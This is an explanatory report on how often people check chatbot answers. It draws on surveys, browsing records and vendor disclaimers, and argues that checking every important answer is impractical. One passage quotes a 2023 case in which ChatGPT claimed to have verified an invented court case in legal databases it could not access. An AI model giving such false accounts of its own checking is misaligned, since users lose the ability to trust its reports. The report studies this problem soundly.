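# How often people check AI answers, and why they cannot check every important one

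## What it means to check an AI answer, and where the advice comes from

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that compose text from patterns in large amounts of earlier writing. They sometimes produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, that read as fluently as true ones. The companies that make these chatbots acknowledge this and advise people to check the answers that matter. Checking, or verification, means any step a user takes to find out whether an answer is true before relying on it. Research on how often people check answers, and on whether anyone could check every important one, is still new.

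### Six ways to check one answer

A patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen. The chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people and links to a health website.

She can first check the answer against what she already knows, because this takes almost no effort. If the chatbot had suggested forty tablets a day, she would have stopped there. But people mostly ask about things they do not know, so they have little knowledge to check the answer against. Illingworth (2026) gives a clear example in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. Claude summarised one of his papers and said it proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. It did not look at memory and contains no such figure. Illingworth caught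 the error because he had written the paper. He says that if someone else had written it, he could not have known from the summary alone.

Opening the link, by contrast, tests whether the source exists and whether it supports the sentence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a comparison of several chatbots, found that ChatGPT's references were sometimes out of date, invented or unrelated to the topic, and warned that a dense set of references can create an "illusion of validity". BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a test of five chatbots on 250 health questions, in which the references were on average only 40% complete. Those chatbots date from early 2025, but Parvez (2026), in *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, still listed made-up sources among the product's main faults in November 2026. Even a genuine source that supports the sentence may not give the reader everything they need. The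 health website may say that ibuprofen is fine for most people, while a warning about blood-pressure medicines is on a different page that the chatbot did not cite.

A separate search can turn up that other page, since the patient no longer depends on the chatbot's choice of sources. She does have to scroll past any AI-written overview, though. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* points out that Google often places one above the ordinary results, so someone who checks Gemini with a Google search may end up reading Gemini again.

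She could also put the question to a second chatbot. How much she learns depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets one question of this kind in twenty wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one question in 400, and agreement would be strong evidence. If both had picked up the same mistakes from the same web pages, they would both be wrong on one question in twenty, and agreement would add nothing. Real chatbots presumably fall somewhere between. Asking the *same* chatbot again is an even weaker check. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a reply in which ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked a court case it had invented and to have found it in two legal databases, neither of which it could reach. Chatbots can now search the web, and OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* describes search as available by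 default. A second request may therefore bring up real documents, but the user still has to open them to check the answer.

An *independent check* uses something that does not share the answer's likely errors, such as an original document or a test.

A pharmacist is independent in this sense and, unlike any of the earlier checks, can correct the question. The patient did not mention her kidneys, her age or the water tablet she also takes, and the safety of ibuprofen with lisinopril depends on such details. Consulting an expert takes time and sometimes money, and experts make mistakes. People also misjudge who is an expert. In *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, the economist Joshua Gans notes that "checking" in practice means searching, consulting one's intuition or asking someone who seems to know, and that searching and intuition have their own problems.

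Finally, some answers can be tested directly. Course notes from the University of Delaware advise students who receive a new function from an AI to run it on inputs whose correct result they can compute or look up. If the function returns the wrong result, the student knows it is faulty, whatever the chatbot wrote about it. The patient asking about ibuprofen could test the answer only by taking the tablets, which she wanted advice on before doing, and strain on the kidneys may cause no symptom she would notice. For work other than code, Anthropic's *Discernment toolkit* suggests that people write their own tests, such as a list of rules against which a lawyer compares contract language. Such a list catches the kinds of failure its author thought of, but it cannot establish that a fact is true.

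### The wording of the warnings

The footnote under every Gemini conversation reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" (BGR). In June 2025, the line in Claude's chat window was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double check cited sources" (TechSparx, 2025). OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT includes "Please check important information" and recommends visiting links directly when accuracy matters.

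Earlier warnings described the product without telling users to check its answers. Screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a collection of ChatGPT disclaimers, show a notice from the free research preview saying that the system was "not intended to give advice". The 2023 version that Willison quotes said only that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

The contracts go further than the footnotes. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid treating output as a "sole source of truth" and oblige the user to evaluate it for accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter: users should not rely on any output "without independently confirming" that it is accurate, and there is no exception for trivial matters. Google (2026), in its general terms, tells people not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other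 professional advice unless the terms of a particular service allow it, and Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* repeats this for Gemini. Microsoft had the bluntest version. The terms for its Copilot assistant described the product as "for entertainment purposes only", until the line drew criticism and the company promised to change what it called legacy language, as TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026) reported. (Such clauses also help to shield the companies from liability, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) explains.)

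Read literally, Anthropic's contract would require a user to confirm a dinner recipe, and Google's would require the patient not to rely on Gemini for anything about her medicines. Hardly anyone follows either rule. The usual advice is milder and concerns important answers. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* says users should "always check with a qualified expert" on health, legal and financial decisions. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, takes a similar view of Claude, calling it helpful and often right but "worth double-checking on anything that matters".

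Most of these lines leave out how to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and had them mark up sample warnings with positive and negative highlighters. The respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew, and preferred direct instructions to verify. Some wanted more detail, including one who wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check." The team came from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, so Google, which writes such warnings, has evidence that readers dislike the vague ones. But a warning that people like may not change what they do. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design guidance, presents Gemini's notice as a way to reduce misplaced reliance,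 and adds that measures of this kind can backfire. Warnings inside the answers have become less common, at least in medicine, which leaves users more reliant on the footnote. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports on a study of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers that found fewer reminders that a chatbot is no substitute for a doctor.

### The rule at its strongest

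The advice, which this report calls the check-everything-important rule, is that people may rely on AI freely if they verify each answer that matters. It applies only to important answers, though it is easy to caricature as a demand to verify everything. That demand would be absurd because double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observes.

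The rule requires care only where a mistake would be serious. A person who wants a rhyme for a birthday card or ideas for dinner can use the answer without checking it, and most use of chatbots may well be like that. The user also knows better than any company which answers matter, since the same question about ibuprofen may come from a patient or from a novelist. People already treat other advice this way, and most would verify a stranger's advice on a mortgage but not a restaurant tip. The Delaware notes apply the same rule to code, where a student reads through a one-line change but works through the mathematics of a numerical method on paper.

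A little arithmetic shows why the rule is sensible and also what it leaves out. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong in a way that matters, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

Illingworth himself asks for the original source, which he says takes about two minutes. Suppose one answer in fifty is wrong and the check always finds the error. If a wrong answer takes an hour to put right, the check saves an average of 1.2 minutes, which is less time than it takes, so it is not worth making. It is clearly worth making when a wrong answer takes ten hours to put right, because the average saving is then twelve minutes.

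The rule uses only *L*, which is a reasonable shortcut because users have some idea of the stakes and very little idea of *p*. (Another of Kelley's respondents asked how often AI is wrong, and none of the warnings quoted above gives a figure.) But the other terms still matter. If the patient's only check is her own hunch about ibuprofen, *d* is close to zero, however important the question is. Some people use a different test instead of importance. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who gave a usable answer about checking said that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This amounts to guessing *p* from the look of the text, and the researchers warn that people who do this will never check an answer whose errors are all hard to spot.

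### Two opposite errors, and a bias

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still follow its answer because a deadline is ten minutes away. The patient overrelies if she takes ibuprofen because the chatbot mistakenly said yes. She underrelies if the yes was correct for her but she stays in pain because she never believes chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected underreliance although it can do as much harm, and cites evidence that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is substantially more accurate than humans.

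*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automated systems and decision aids and found two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not raise it. An example of the second is when a chatbot leaves out the blood-pressure tablets and the patient does not think of them either. The review found the bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. If this carries over to chatbots, footnotes telling people to check the answers will not prevent it either. It may not carry over fully, since watching a control panel is rather different from reading a paragraph.

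A low checking rate is not a fault in itself, because someone who checks only five answers in a hundred may have picked the five that mattered. Even a person who checks fifty may miss the only dangerous one. Aviation researchers had the same difficulty judging whether pilots were "complacent". *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and then measures how far people depart from it. Even the best strategy leaves the automated task unwatched some of the time. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected to the word altogether, because to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

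To say that people check AI answers too rarely, we need to know how often the answers were wrong and how much harm the errors would have caused.

### How researchers measure checking

The cheapest way to find out how often people check AI answers is to ask them. Surveys can capture checks that no computer records, such as a call to a pharmacist or a moment's thought. But respondents like to appear careful, so they may say they check more than they do. Their answers also tend to be vague. Kelley and colleagues asked an open question about checking, and 28% of the 890 usable replies were broadly "yes", which could mean checking every answer or checking one last month. For both reasons, survey figures are best read as an upper limit on how often people check.

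Researchers can instead record what people do, for example by measuring the *source click rate*, which is the share of AI answers after which people open a cited source. People can't exaggerate how often they check in a click record, but these records mostly undercount checking because they miss people who ask a pharmacist, look in a book or search on another device. They can also count a click as a check when the person only glanced at the page and closed it. Such records usually don't show whether the answer was right, so they can't by themselves separate a sensible decision not to check from a careless one.

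The third method supplies that missing fact, because researchers insert a wrong answer on purpose, a *planted error*, and see who catches it. The simplest measure is the *follow rate*, the share of cases in which people adopt the AI's answer. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person who agrees with the AI may have already held the same view. Some experiments therefore collect an answer before and after the advice, and count how often people switch. When the answer is a number, researchers can also compute the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer divided by the gap between that answer and their first one. Someone who guesses that a crowd numbers 400, hears 600 from the AI and settles on 550 has a weight of 150/200, or 0.75. All of these measures cover only the outcome. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational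 Language Models* (2026) objects that outcomes cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", and looks at how people read, edit and verify during the interaction.

Planting errors introduces its own distortion, in a direction that is hard to predict. Participants usually have nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so they may check less than they would for their own medicines. But they also know they are being studied, and the experiment may contain far more errors than ordinary use does, which can make them more alert. The results also depend heavily on which error the researchers plant. Almost any group would look vigilant if the error were an instruction to take forty tablets a day, while most would look careless if it were a missing sentence about lisinopril.

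## What people say they do: surveys of AI users

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,500 people in April 2026, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Of the roughly 1,100 who used chatbots, 89.5% said checking the answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they check regularly. Another 34.6% said they check sometimes, and 35.5% said they rarely or never do.

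With a sample of this size, chance alone could shift each figure by about three percentage points, and the wording could shift it further. F-Secure's summary describes the 35.5% as people who rarely or never check responses that "sound confident", but its chart uses the same number for answers in general. The two may be close, since chatbots sound confident most of the time. Still, some people who rarely or never check confident answers may look up hedged ones.

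### Why people leave answers unchecked

F-Secure also asked what stops people from checking, and let them give several reasons. The most common was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by thinking the answer was already good enough (34.4%), checking taking too long (19.2%) and not knowing how to check (15.4%).

These reasons fit fairly well with the condition given earlier, that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. Someone with no reliable source has a low *d*, the chance that a check would reveal an error. Someone who finds checking slow has a high *c*, the time and effort a check takes. Someone who finds the answer good enough has guessed that *p*, the chance of an error, is small. But the list has no option for a question too trivial to be worth checking, which is probably the best reason not to check. Some of the people who chose "good enough" may have meant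 that.

A missing source tops the list, which is odd because 76.8% of people search online when they do check. They may find plenty of pages and not know which to believe. In a survey by the document-sharing company Scribd (2026), 37% said their biggest difficulty when researching something was working out which sources to trust, and about half as many named the next most common difficulty.

When F-Secure asked why people do not question an answer, 47.3% said they stop once it sounds right, and 21.8% said they don't always have the time or energy to check. Of those who stop once an answer sounds right, 61.2% gave no other reason. F-Secure concludes that people stop because the answer satisfies them, rather than because they are tired. The figures fit this conclusion, though tiredness may also make people easier to satisfy without their noticing.

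F-Secure also claims that people make no more effort to check sensitive answers than casual ones, but its published results include no checking rates by topic to support this. There is some evidence against the claim. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly open questions, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One of them trusts ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when the information has to be correct. Since people had to bring this up themselves, the true share may well be higher. However, these answers are about trust, and people who trust an answer less do not necessarily check it.

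### Broad and narrow users

People who use chatbots for many kinds of task check the answers less often than people who use them for only a few. This is the largest difference in the survey, and it is too large to be chance. Among broad users, who make up 64% of the sample, 41.4% rarely or never check and 24.7% check regularly. Among narrow users, who keep to certain kinds of task or to simple, low-stakes ones, 25.8% rarely or never check and 36.8% check regularly.

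Whether people accept an answer because it sounds right also seems to depend more on how many kinds of task they use chatbots for than on how often they use them. F-Secure reports that 44.1% of weekly users accept an answer once it sounds right, compared with 58.1% of people who use a chatbot several times a day. The gap is about twice as wide between people who stick to low-stakes tasks (28.6%) and those who use chatbots for many kinds of task (59.7%).

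Using AI for everything may make people careless, but the causation could also run the other way, and a survey that questions each person once cannot show which came first. F-Secure describes both possibilities, which are equally plausible. Someone who only asks about recipes learns how good the chatbot is at recipes, while someone who asks about recipes, code and medical symptoms in the same week may come to feel that the tool is generally fine. Alternatively, people who never checked much may have started using AI for more things because they did not notice its mistakes.

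Temperament could also explain both habits, since a cautious person would limit what they ask and check the answers. In favour of this explanation, people who stick to low-stakes tasks are the least likely to accept an answer just because it sounds right, even though they have the least to lose if it is wrong.

Respondents may also judge "regularly" by the share of answers they check rather than the number. Someone who asks forty questions a day and checks five answers might well say "rarely", despite making 35 checks a week, while someone who asks two questions a week and checks one answer might say "regularly". To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI for more things, or ask a random half of a group to take up new uses.

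### Why other surveys give such different numbers

In other surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who say they check AI answers ranges from about one in six to nearly nine in ten. According to Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), 17.4% of AI users always verify what they are told. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) found 31% worldwide. Workers tend to report more checking. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 40% of American workers said they review AI output every time, and in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 56% of employees said they verify it most of the time or always. Scribd reported 67%. Allwork.Space (2026), in *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It*, describes the survey with the highest figure, in which nearly nine in ten engineers told Omni Calculator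 that they verify AI output before relying on it.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Figure | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Spark Digital | 2,127 US adults | "Always" verify AI information | 17.4% | Publicity, survey research |
| F-Secure | About 1,100 chatbot users, US and UK | Check "regularly" | 29.9% | Security software |
| EY | Over 15,000 people, 15 countries | Agree that they have to check AI results | 31% | Audits, consulting |
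| Resume Now | 1,012 employed US adults | Review AI output every time | 40% | Résumé-writing tools |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries | Verify accuracy most of the time or always | 56% | Audits, consulting (KPMG) |
| Scribd | 1,500 US readers of online documents | Validate information always or frequently | 67% | Access to documents |
| Omni Calculator, in Allwork.Space | Over 400 engineers and students | Verify before relying on AI output | Nearly 90% | Online calculators |

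Much of the variation between surveys comes from how often people must check to be counted as checking. Clear Spark Digital's headline figure was the 17% of respondents who always verify AI answers, but only about 12% rarely or never do, and the remaining 70% or so fall in between. The company could have reported instead that nearly nine in ten AI users check at least some of the time.

In the Melbourne survey, most employees said they usually verify the accuracy of AI output, but most also said they had relied on it without evaluating it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers around the end of 2024. Asked how often they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, 34% of employees said never, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. The last two groups add up to 66%, the figure the press picked up, which includes people who had done this only once.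 Asked how often they verify accuracy, 4% said never and 40% said rarely or sometimes, leaving 56% who verify more often. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them usually verify and have also let something through, as one would expect of fairly careful people with deadlines. Similarly, employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and also more likely to report engaging critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%).

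The meaning of the 66% figure changed as others repeated it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* stays close to the survey question, saying that two thirds of employees report that they "have used AI output in their work without evaluating it". Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews article *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust*, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work. Ryser and colleagues wrote that 66% of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy". Both of these versions describe a usual practice, but the survey asked about something employees may have done only once.

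EY's 31% may measure how many users feel they have to check AI results, rather than how many do. In EY's German presentation of the results, respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement that reads roughly "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability". The heading above it presents the share who agreed as the share who check, and news reports did the same, including those by the agency dpa-AFX (2025) and in The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output*. But people may check out of habit without feeling that they have to, or agree that they have to and never do it.

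The differences between countries suggest that the item partly measures how satisfied people are. South Koreans were the most likely to agree that they have to check (42%) and the least likely to say that AI understands their needs (61%). Germans were the most likely to say that AI understands their needs (80%), and only 27% agreed that they have to check. France does not fit this pattern, because a below-average 70% said that AI understands their needs, yet only 23% agreed that they have to check. If satisfaction plays a part, a low figure could mean that people are careless or that AI is serving them well, and the survey data don't show which.

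Some surveys did not ask specifically about AI answers. Scribd's 67% is the share of respondents who always or frequently validate "information", which could include a news story or a product review. Respondents were less careful with AI, as 59% had used unverified AI information to support a professional decision in the past month.

Resume Now's headline figure is that 35% of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output. It seems to have reached this by adding the 18% who usually trust the output as it is to the 17% who review it only when something seems off. If so, about half of the 35% do check when they see a reason to. It is also unclear who was counted, since only 40% of the 1,012 respondents had used AI for work, and Resume Now doesn't say whether the others answered the question.

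Respondents also differ in what they count as a check. Among the AI users in Clear Spark Digital's survey, 72% check answers with Google and 46% look at the sources the AI provides, but 41% ask the same AI tool follow-up questions and 15% ask a different one. F-Secure found that 35.3% of users had used AI to fact-check AI, while 30.9% admitted relying on an answer without any check. Someone who only asks the chatbot whether it is sure can truthfully say in a survey that they always check. The share of people who regularly make an independent check must therefore be lower than the share who say they regularly check.

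### Who answers, and what they want to admit

Differences between the samples explain some of the remaining spread. Engineers are trained to redo calculations by hand, so the figure of nearly nine in ten is believable for them but a poor guide to anyone else. Scribd surveyed only people who had read or downloaded a document online in the past six months, who presumably care more than most about sources. Clear Spark Digital recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Only 2.4% of Clear Spark's respondents had never used an AI tool to find information, whereas 280 of the 1,500 people in F-Secure's survey in the same month, or nearly one in five, were non-users. Clear Spark's survey is therefore good evidence about keen internet users but rather weaker evidence about "Americans", as its headline calls them.

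Social pressure mostly raises the reported rates of checking, because most people believe they ought to check (89.5% in F-Secure's survey). The University of Melbourne and KPMG kept their survey anonymous for this reason, but still warn that employees may have underreported complacent use. The effect is probably stronger at work, where an unchecked answer can look like negligence.

A flattering survey question can make people seem to rely more on their own judgment. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* reports that in another Resume Now survey, run in 2026, 97% of workers said they turn first to their own judgment, coworkers or managers for work decisions. That figure gives a very different picture of American offices from the 35% who rarely or only occasionally review AI output. The two are compatible, though, because a person can judge a chatbot's answer to be right without reviewing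 it.

Most of the sponsors have something to gain from the topic. F-Secure sells security products to consumers, and it asked non-users whether a security guarantee would win them over. It did publish the discouraging result that 51.4% would still stay away. KPMG and EY sell audits and advice to companies that worry about how their staff use AI. Scribd, which hosts documents uploaded by users, announced that people trust human experts and their documents far more than AI summaries. Clear Spark Digital sells press coverage and original survey research, so its survey is also an example of what it sells. None of this shows that anyone altered a figure. But a sponsor can choose which result goes in the headline, and "only 17% always check" attracts more attention than "most people check sometimes".

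Research institutes and pollsters with no such product have asked narrower questions. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries about the AI-written answers that now appear above search results. Of those who had seen one, 33% said they always or often click the links in it, and 37% said they sometimes do. A summary by the Social Science Research Council adds that 28% rarely or never do. This is probably the best independent figure for what people say they do, though it covers only clicking links in AI search answers. Results also vary with the sample. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reports that when the trend-tracking company Exploding Topics asked more than 1,000 web users a similar question, only 18.6% said they always or usually click through.

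The pollster YouGov asked Britons about errors in AI answers, not about whether they check them. In its *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 23% of people who use AI to find facts said they encounter made-up or incorrect answers very or fairly often, and 17% said they had never noticed one. Some of the 17% may ask easy questions, and others may never have looked for errors. The share who had never noticed an error falls to 11% among people who use AI for facts every day, perhaps only because they have seen more answers.

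### The claim that 92% never check

A much starker figure comes from *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a web page by AI Reliance Test that promotes a quiz about AI habits. It claims that 92% of AI users "never fact-check the answers they receive", but credits this to "a 2025 report" that it doesn't name.

The most likely origin of the claim that 92% of people never check AI answers is the Exploding Topics survey. Martin's October 2025 headline was that only 8% of people always check sources, which leaves 92% who do not. AI Reliance Test also invites its readers to join "the 8% who actually verify". No document confirms the link, but if it is right, someone changed "does not always check" to "never checks", and the 92% would include people who check nine answers out of ten.

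The claim is false by a wide margin. Only 4% of the employees in the Melbourne survey said they never verify AI output. About 12% of Clear Spark Digital's respondents and 35.5% of F-Secure's said they rarely or never check. Social pressure leads some people who don't check to say they do, but for the claim to be true, most of those who said they check sometimes or regularly would have to be lying.

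Vaguer versions are harder to test. In October 2026 the technology site TechRadar said in the headline of Cawley (2026), *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, that "barely any workers are verifying information given to them by AI". The headline gives no figure, and it could be true if it means that few workers check every answer against an original document. If it means that few workers check at all, it is hard to reconcile with the 56% in the Melbourne survey who say they do so most of the time or always, or the 40% in Resume Now's who say every time, even if many of them are exaggerating.

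## What browsing and chat records show

In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of the people who had seen an AI-written answer above their search results said they always or often click the links in it. US browsing records suggest that people click those links in about one in a hundred such answers.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who let an app track them throughout March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places on many results pages. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to such pages, and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. A shortage of links can't explain the 1%, since 88%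 of the summaries cited three or more sources.

The app recorded which pages people visited and when, but not what they clicked, so the researchers ran every search again in April, saved the links on the results page, and compared them with the page each person had opened next. If that page matched one of the first three sources in the summary, they counted it as a click on the summary, even if the ordinary results also linked to it. The 1% may therefore be slightly too high.

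Other features of the method make the figure too low. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a later paper on the same data, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) point out that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more". The method would not count someone who opened the fourth source on that longer list, or someone who tried an ordinary result first and then came back to the summary. Google's summary in April may also have differed from the one the person saw in March, so a real click could match nothing on the saved page.

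Many checks don't involve the summary's links. A patient who doubts a summary's claim about ibuprofen may open an ordinary result, search again, or go straight to a health website she trusts. The Pew data don't distinguish her from someone who was shopping or had lost interest, even in the roughly two thirds of all searches that ended with the person moving elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result.

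For a similar reason, the difference between 15% and 8% does not measure a fall in checking. Without a summary, people usually have to open a page to get an answer, so most of those clicks are ordinary reading. With a summary, they can read Google's paraphrase on the results page instead of the original, and few take the extra step of checking whether the paraphrase is right.

Google rejected the study, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", the marketing news site PPC Land reported. Searches that bring up summaries do differ from the rest. For example, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one. Chapekis and colleagues therefore controlled for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and found that people still clicked less when there was a summary. They also estimate that someone one standard deviation above average in readiness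 to click has about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result. The low average may therefore combine a few people who often open sources with many who almost never do.

A field experiment deals with Google's objection more convincingly. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension that recorded their clicks directly for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a random group of them, the extension also hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure. When Google had produced a summary, 72% of searches led to no click on an outside website if people could see it, against 54% if the extension had hidden it. On searches without a summary, the two groups behaved alike. (In a June revision, which PPC Land describes, the figures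 are 73% and 54%.)

The experiment counted clicks from anywhere on the results page, so it gives no newer figure for cited sources alone, but it hints at how much the Pew method missed. People opened an outside page after 28% of searches with a visible summary, compared with 9% of visits in the Pew data. Without a summary, the figures were roughly 50% and 15%, so the experiment's figure is about three times as high in both cases. Some of this gap must come from the sample, since Agarwal and Sen recruited people who browse a lot on a desktop computer. Some must come from counting every click after a search instead of only the next page. If the Pew method also missed two thirds of the clicks on summary links, the true click rate for cited sources would still be very low, at about 3%.

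### Clicks from ChatGPT

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They counted each ChatGPT conversation as one session, and counted a new session if the person returned to it after more than an hour. Of 409,133 sessions, 5.4% led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The gap was nearly as wide when they compared the same household's use of the two services.

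The monthly rate for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak of about 6.7% while OpenAI extended web search from paying subscribers to everyone. It may have risen further since. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 statement that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, which suggests that many more answers now come with links.

This 5.4% only approximates how often people click on sources. ChatGPT answered some questions without searching the web, so the user may have had no source to open, and counting only answers with links would give a higher rate. But one session can contain a dozen answers, so the rate per answer would be lower. The researchers also had to leave out website visits with no record of where they came from.

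In the same data, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never opened an outside page from it in ten months. But these households averaged only about seven sessions each. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of leading to an outside visit, about two thirds of the households would still have had none. The 74.4% therefore mostly reflects how little many households used ChatGPT on a desktop computer, and is weak evidence that most households refuse to look at sources.

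The sites people visited next give some idea of why they clicked. Compared with Google, ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors to reference works, academic research and online software tools, and a smaller share to social media. Someone who opens a journal article may be checking a claim, but people opening a software tool probably just plan to use it. Outside visits were most common when people were also browsing technical websites (13.6% of sessions) or academic ones (12.9%). Programmers and researchers may check more, or they may need the original document for their work. The rate was among the lowest when people were browsing reference sites, perhaps because some already had an encyclopedia open and could check an answer there without clicking anything in ChatGPT.

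### Twelve students who were asked to judge accuracy

Most people who read an AI answer are trying to get something done and have not been asked to assess it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, however, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told 12 undergraduates to study chatbot answers and evaluate their accuracy. They gave the students questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, to put to nine chatbots. They did not mention the references, which the students were free to open, and they recorded the students' mouse movements.

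Even though the task was about accuracy, the students mostly didn't hover over or click the references. They did so most with ChatGPT, hovering over a reference about 22% of the time and clicking one about 12% of the time. Hovering often brings up a small preview, which may be enough to tell a government website from a personal blog, but not whether the page supports the sentence. Clicking a reference didn't check much of the answer either, since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer.

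The sample of twelve students is far too small to show how often other people click. If one student had clicked after every answer and the other eleven had never clicked, the click rate would have been 8%. The differences between chatbots could easily come from one or two people, and the chatbots date from mid-2025.

The students were mostly satisfied with the answers and seldom opened a source, even for chatbots whose references were poor. Ouyang and Narechania suggest from this that the students relied on how plausible an answer seemed. That is likely, but a student who learned about leaves at school could judge the answer from memory, which is a weak but real check. The poor quality of the references could hardly have led students to click more, since they would often have had to open the references to discover it.

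### Clicks people expect to make

People expect to click far more than they do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a column in the trade publication Press Gazette, describes a British survey by Ipsos for the publishers' association AOP. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. In the American records of Shi and colleagues, almost exactly the same share of ChatGPT households opened an outside page from ChatGPT at least once in ten months. The two studies covered different countries and counted different links, and many of the American households were light users. Still, it is hard to reconcile a quarter of people expecting to click after a single response with outside visits in 5.4% of sessions.

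People don't seem to overstate their clicking by a consistent amount, which makes it hard for researchers to correct the surveys. In the Ipsos survey, 34% expected to click a source after a Google search with an AI Overview, and slightly more, 37%, expected to in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. But when Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of people to AI Mode for every search, those who stayed clicked less than people using ordinary Google. In AI Mode, 70% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 60% in ordinary Google. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because many people in the AI Mode group quit or found a way around it.

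The survey also found that about a third of users felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely trusted it. There is little point in opening a page you won't believe, but skipping a trusted one is riskier because an AI can cite a respected newspaper and still misreport what it said.

### Checks people type into the chat

Chat records can show when someone asks the chatbot for a source or tells it that a figure looks wrong, which browsing records can't. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for such behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. It used a list of 24 behaviours that the list's designers associate with skilled use of AI, 11 of which can appear in a conversation. For each of the 11, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified whether the behaviour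 was present in each conversation.

Users checked "facts and claims that matter" in 8.7% of conversations, the lowest rate of the 11 behaviours. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%. They built on or refined earlier answers much more often, in 85.7% of conversations.

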